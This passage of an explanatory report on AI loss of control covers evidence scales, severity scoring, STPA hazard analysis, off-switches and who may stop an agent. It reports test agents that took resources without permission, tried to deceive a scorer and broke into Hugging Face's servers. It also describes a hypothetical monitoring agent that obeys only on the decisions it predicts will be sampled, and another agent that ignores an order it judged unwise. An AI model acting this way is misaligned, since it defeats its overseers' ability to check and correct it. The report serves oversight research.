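They then grade the overall situation by where the indications appear and how serious they are.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
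| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, and large-scale harm with few ways to contain it |

The attack on Hugging Face shows a weakness of this scale, which assumes that the effects of a test stay within the test. The agents were taking a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but they acquired resources without permission, tried to deceive a scorer and broke into a real company's servers, which resembles level 4.

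Collecting the evidence is also difficult. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) examines ways to find the seven indicators in public sources, such as forums and published transcripts, and concludes that no single technique covers them all. Analysts may mistake marketing for evidence of misalignment, or overlook harmful behaviour because the output looks plausible.

Warning signs are useful only if people have time to act on them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, which would give people that time. They can rely on warning signs without deciding whether loss of control is avoidable in principle, but this method would fail if a system hid every sign until it no longer needed to.

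### Grading by severity and persistence

To distinguish inconveniences from catastrophes, Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research sort losses of control into three degrees, based on severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

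They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. Four of those 12 ended in human extinction. Stix and colleagues converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

They placed the boundary between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. That amount is roughly today's equivalent of the $1 billion that the US government used in 2011 as its highest economic threshold for a national-level event. The cheapest of the 12 concrete scenarios cost about $30 billion and scores 71, so none of them was a deviation.

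The logarithm lets one graph show such different costs, but it also makes catastrophes look closer in cost than they are. An event that cost $5.5 trillion would score 86, although it would cost only a hundredth as much as one that scored 100.

A more serious problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes of the graph, so the data do not yet distinguish a terrible event that ends in a day from a milder one that nobody can end. The distinction is sound and matters for control, because the milder event is the one people have lost the ability to correct.

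Because researchers understand models' abilities and tendencies poorly, Stix and colleagues recommend focusing on the conditions in which a model is deployed. For each use, they suggest asking how much is at stake and what the system can affect and is permitted to do, then removing whatever the task does not require. For instance, an agent that sorts a hospital's appointments may need to read the calendar and propose changes, but it doesn't need to send payments.

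Their view of necessity is more pessimistic than this advice suggests. They think economic and strategic pressure will probably give advanced systems enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something sets it off. The trigger could be misalignment or a plain malfunction, which could occur even if researchers solved alignment. They conclude that society is highly unlikely to avoid such a threat forever, but they think people could hold it in "perennial suspension" by monitoring systems, restricting them and preparing for emergencies. In their account, whether the threat leads to a loss of control depends on how well people maintain these defences.

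### Hazard analysis of a control loop

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), another method used by safety engineers, looks for dangerous interactions in a whole system instead of a broken part. It grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, one of the critics of Perrow's theory of normal accidents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts STPA to systems that contain AI and applies it to an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads terrorism suspects' chats and flags bomb plots for human officers.

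| Step | Question | Answer for the chat monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which loss must people prevent, and which state of the system could lead to it? | A bomb explodes in a crowded place, after a plot went unidentified |
| 2 | Who controls what, by which actions and with what feedback? | Human controllers check samples of the agent's decisions, compare them with news from other sources, and can adjust or withdraw the agent |
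| 3 | Which control actions could be unsafe? | The controllers leave a faulty agent in service, change it needlessly, act too late, or put it back into service too soon |
| 4 | Why might that happen? | Among other reasons, the samples make the agent look better than it is |

In one scenario for the last step, the agent can predict which decisions the controllers will sample, so it follows its instructions in those cases and ignores them in others. The controllers see good results and leave the agent alone, and a plot goes unflagged. They carry out their checks as planned and could withdraw the agent at any time, but they lose control because the agent has influenced the information that would have led them to act.

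The controllers can address this by choosing their samples at random after the agent has made its decisions, so that it cannot predict them. They can also rely more on the other sources, which the agent doesn't control. Suppose the agent misses 20 percent of plots, and the agency learns of ten plots in other ways. The chance that the agent flagged all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so comparing its flags with those ten plots would probably reveal the problem, provided the plots were typical.

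In another scenario, obedience conflicts with safety. The controllers order the agent to flag every chat that contains a certain word. The agent works out that this would bury the officers in false alarms, so it doesn't comply. The controllers notice and force it to obey. This restores their control over the agent but gives them less control over the outcome they care about, because the officers are now more likely to miss a real plot.

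Analysts using STPA look for causes of loss of control in how people, machines and information fit together, and people can change most of the causes they find. In that respect, STPA treats loss of control as accidental. But Barrett and colleagues allow that very advanced AI may be uncontrollable, in which case nobody could draw a working control loop. They suggest the attempt would still be useful if it showed designers that they should not build the system.

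The hazard analysis covers only a simple loop with human controllers and a system already in use. It leaves out groups of cooperating agents and systems that improve themselves, and no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. The method is therefore more useful for identifying how a given arrangement could fail than for proving that it won't.

### The UN panel on guarantees

In July 2026, a panel of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report finds "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", growing evidence that they already do, and a lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The panel describes these findings as a broad consensus, so individual members may not agree with every point.

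The finding is about how an agent responds to its instructions, and people can still guarantee some limits on what it is able to do. An agent on a computer with no network connection cannot send an email, whatever its weights contain. Nobody can guarantee that a trained model will obey an instruction not to send one.

In the United Nations (2026) announcement of the assessment, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The word "currently" leaves open whether better methods could provide that guarantee. The lack of a guarantee also does not show that control is impossible, since employers cannot guarantee how their staff will behave either. People can reasonably proceed without a guarantee when the risk is small, but the case for demanding one gets stronger as the possible harm becomes larger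 and harder to reverse.

According to the panel, this creates a dilemma for governments. If they act early, they have little evidence to justify costly decisions, but if they wait for clear evidence, they may miss the chance to act. Companies also hold much of the evidence, because they design many of the safety tests for their own models and choose much of what they share with officials.

### How likely experts think it is

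Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes some who consider it implausible, some who consider it likely, and others who see a modest risk that deserves attention because the outcome would be so severe. The report gives no percentages for these views, and the groups may not all have the same event in mind.

The estimated probability of loss of control can change completely with the definition, and it also depends on the period covered. Under the EU code's definition, loss of control has arguably happened already, which would make its probability 100 percent. A permanent loss of control by all of humanity is a much rarer event. A constant risk of 1 percent a year amounts to about 10 percent over ten years and 39 percent over fifty. Stix and colleagues consider it highly likely that society will eventually face a threat of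 this kind, but they set no time limit and decline to assign a probability to any scenario.

Even experts who answer the same question may give very different estimates, because small disagreements multiply. Suppose a catastrophe requires that a system become capable of undermining control, that it use this capability, and that people then fail to stop it. An expert who gives each step a 60 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at about 22 percent. An expert who gives each step half that chance, 30 percent, arrives at 2.7 percent, which is one eighth of the first estimate.

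Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make governments treat the risk as a security priority. The figure expresses a judgement about how much risk is too much, not an estimate of the risk, so people can accept it without agreeing on the probability. It is less useful for deciding which precautions are worth taking, because halving a 20 percent risk prevents far more expected harm than halving a 1 percent risk.

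### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

The *Singapore Consensus* has a companion report on agents that sets out ten principles. One of them, interruptibility, is that people should be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent at any point and reverse what it has done, and that the agent should not be able to tamper with these controls. This principle addresses the problem faced by Summer Yue, a contributor to the *Consensus*, who could not stop her email agent from her phone.

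To achieve this, developers should put the off-switch outside the agent's reasoning. A typed order to stop only influences the model's output, whereas a command to the operating system ends the program whatever the model would have written next. In a case study of OpenClaw, the software Yue was using, Singapore's technology regulator also recommended running the off-switch on a separate layer that the agent cannot reach.

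However, ending the program is a crude response to a small problem. IBM has proposed a "containment ladder", in which operators first slow an agent's tool use, then cut off its access to sensitive resources, and permanently shut it down only in critical cases. Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions so that people can undo each group as a unit. These measures help with files and settings, but they can't undo an email that someone has already read.

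The principle of human oversight concerns when a person should decide. Singapore's guidance requires human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions and for any others the user specifies. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some risky tasks.

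Such checks can lose their value even when they stay in place. The AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both warn of approval fatigue, in which users who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. In Anthropic's data, however, experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often, so they may be supervising differently rather than less. The data do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

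The companion report covers agents that malfunction or that someone has hijacked or misused. It explicitly excludes agents that effectively pursue misaligned goals while "functioning exactly as engineered". Its controls therefore target accidental loss of control. Some would also hinder a misaligned agent, since an off-switch the agent cannot reach works whatever its goals are, but they were not designed for an agent that tries to evade them.

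### Who may stop an agent

An AI system can have a working off-switch without it being clear who has the right or duty to use it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button" or a similar procedure. Those people must also be able to override or reverse a system's output, or decide not to use it. China's AI safety framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for highly autonomous operations. Both cover what the machine must allow, but not what happens when two people with access to the button disagree.

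The *Singapore Consensus* divides responsibility by role. Developers build the stop mechanism, and the organisation using the agent decides when to intervene. Whoever controls the computers the agent runs on must halt it and reverse its effects when necessary. That may be the organisation using the agent, the company hosting it, or both.

The online shop and the supplier of its overnight coding agent can both stop the agent. If the supplier sees it doing something suspicious at three in the morning, whether the supplier has the right to stop it immediately may depend on its contract with the shop. Stopping the agent halfway through a repair could also do damage. A contract that settled in advance when the supplier may stop the agent would make a quick decision easier.

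Outsiders are in a weaker position. If an agent attacks a company's servers, the company can block the connection, but it cannot switch off a program on someone else's computer, and it may not know whose agent it is. Hugging Face faced this situation in July 2026. The *Singapore Consensus* therefore also asks for agents to carry traceable identities, so that people can find out who can stop them.

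The guidance does not yet cover how to retire an agent, which would include cancelling its access rights and ending any background tasks it has started. Until somebody has that duty, an agent can keep running because everyone who could stop it assumes someone else will.

### Prohibiting full autonomy

Thresholds and off-switches would do little against a system that nobody could control. The papers that call for a ban on fully autonomous agents start from that worry. They treat loss of control as a necessary consequence of building such agents, but one that society can still avoid by not building them.

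The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes bans, or "red lines", among the ways to reduce risk, and notes that they are hard to agree on and enforce. A ban has to specify what it forbids, and "full autonomy" would be a poor criterion because the term has so many meanings. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a fully autonomous agent still has an emergency off-switch, so a ban based on that scale would cover many agents that people can stop. A ban covering only agents that nobody can direct, correct or stop would apply to no agent known today, and regulators would discover a violation only when they tried to stop an agent and failed.

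A workable rule would name things that inspectors can check before an agent starts, such as whether the agent can tamper with its off-switch or give itself new permissions, and whether a named person is responsible for stopping it.
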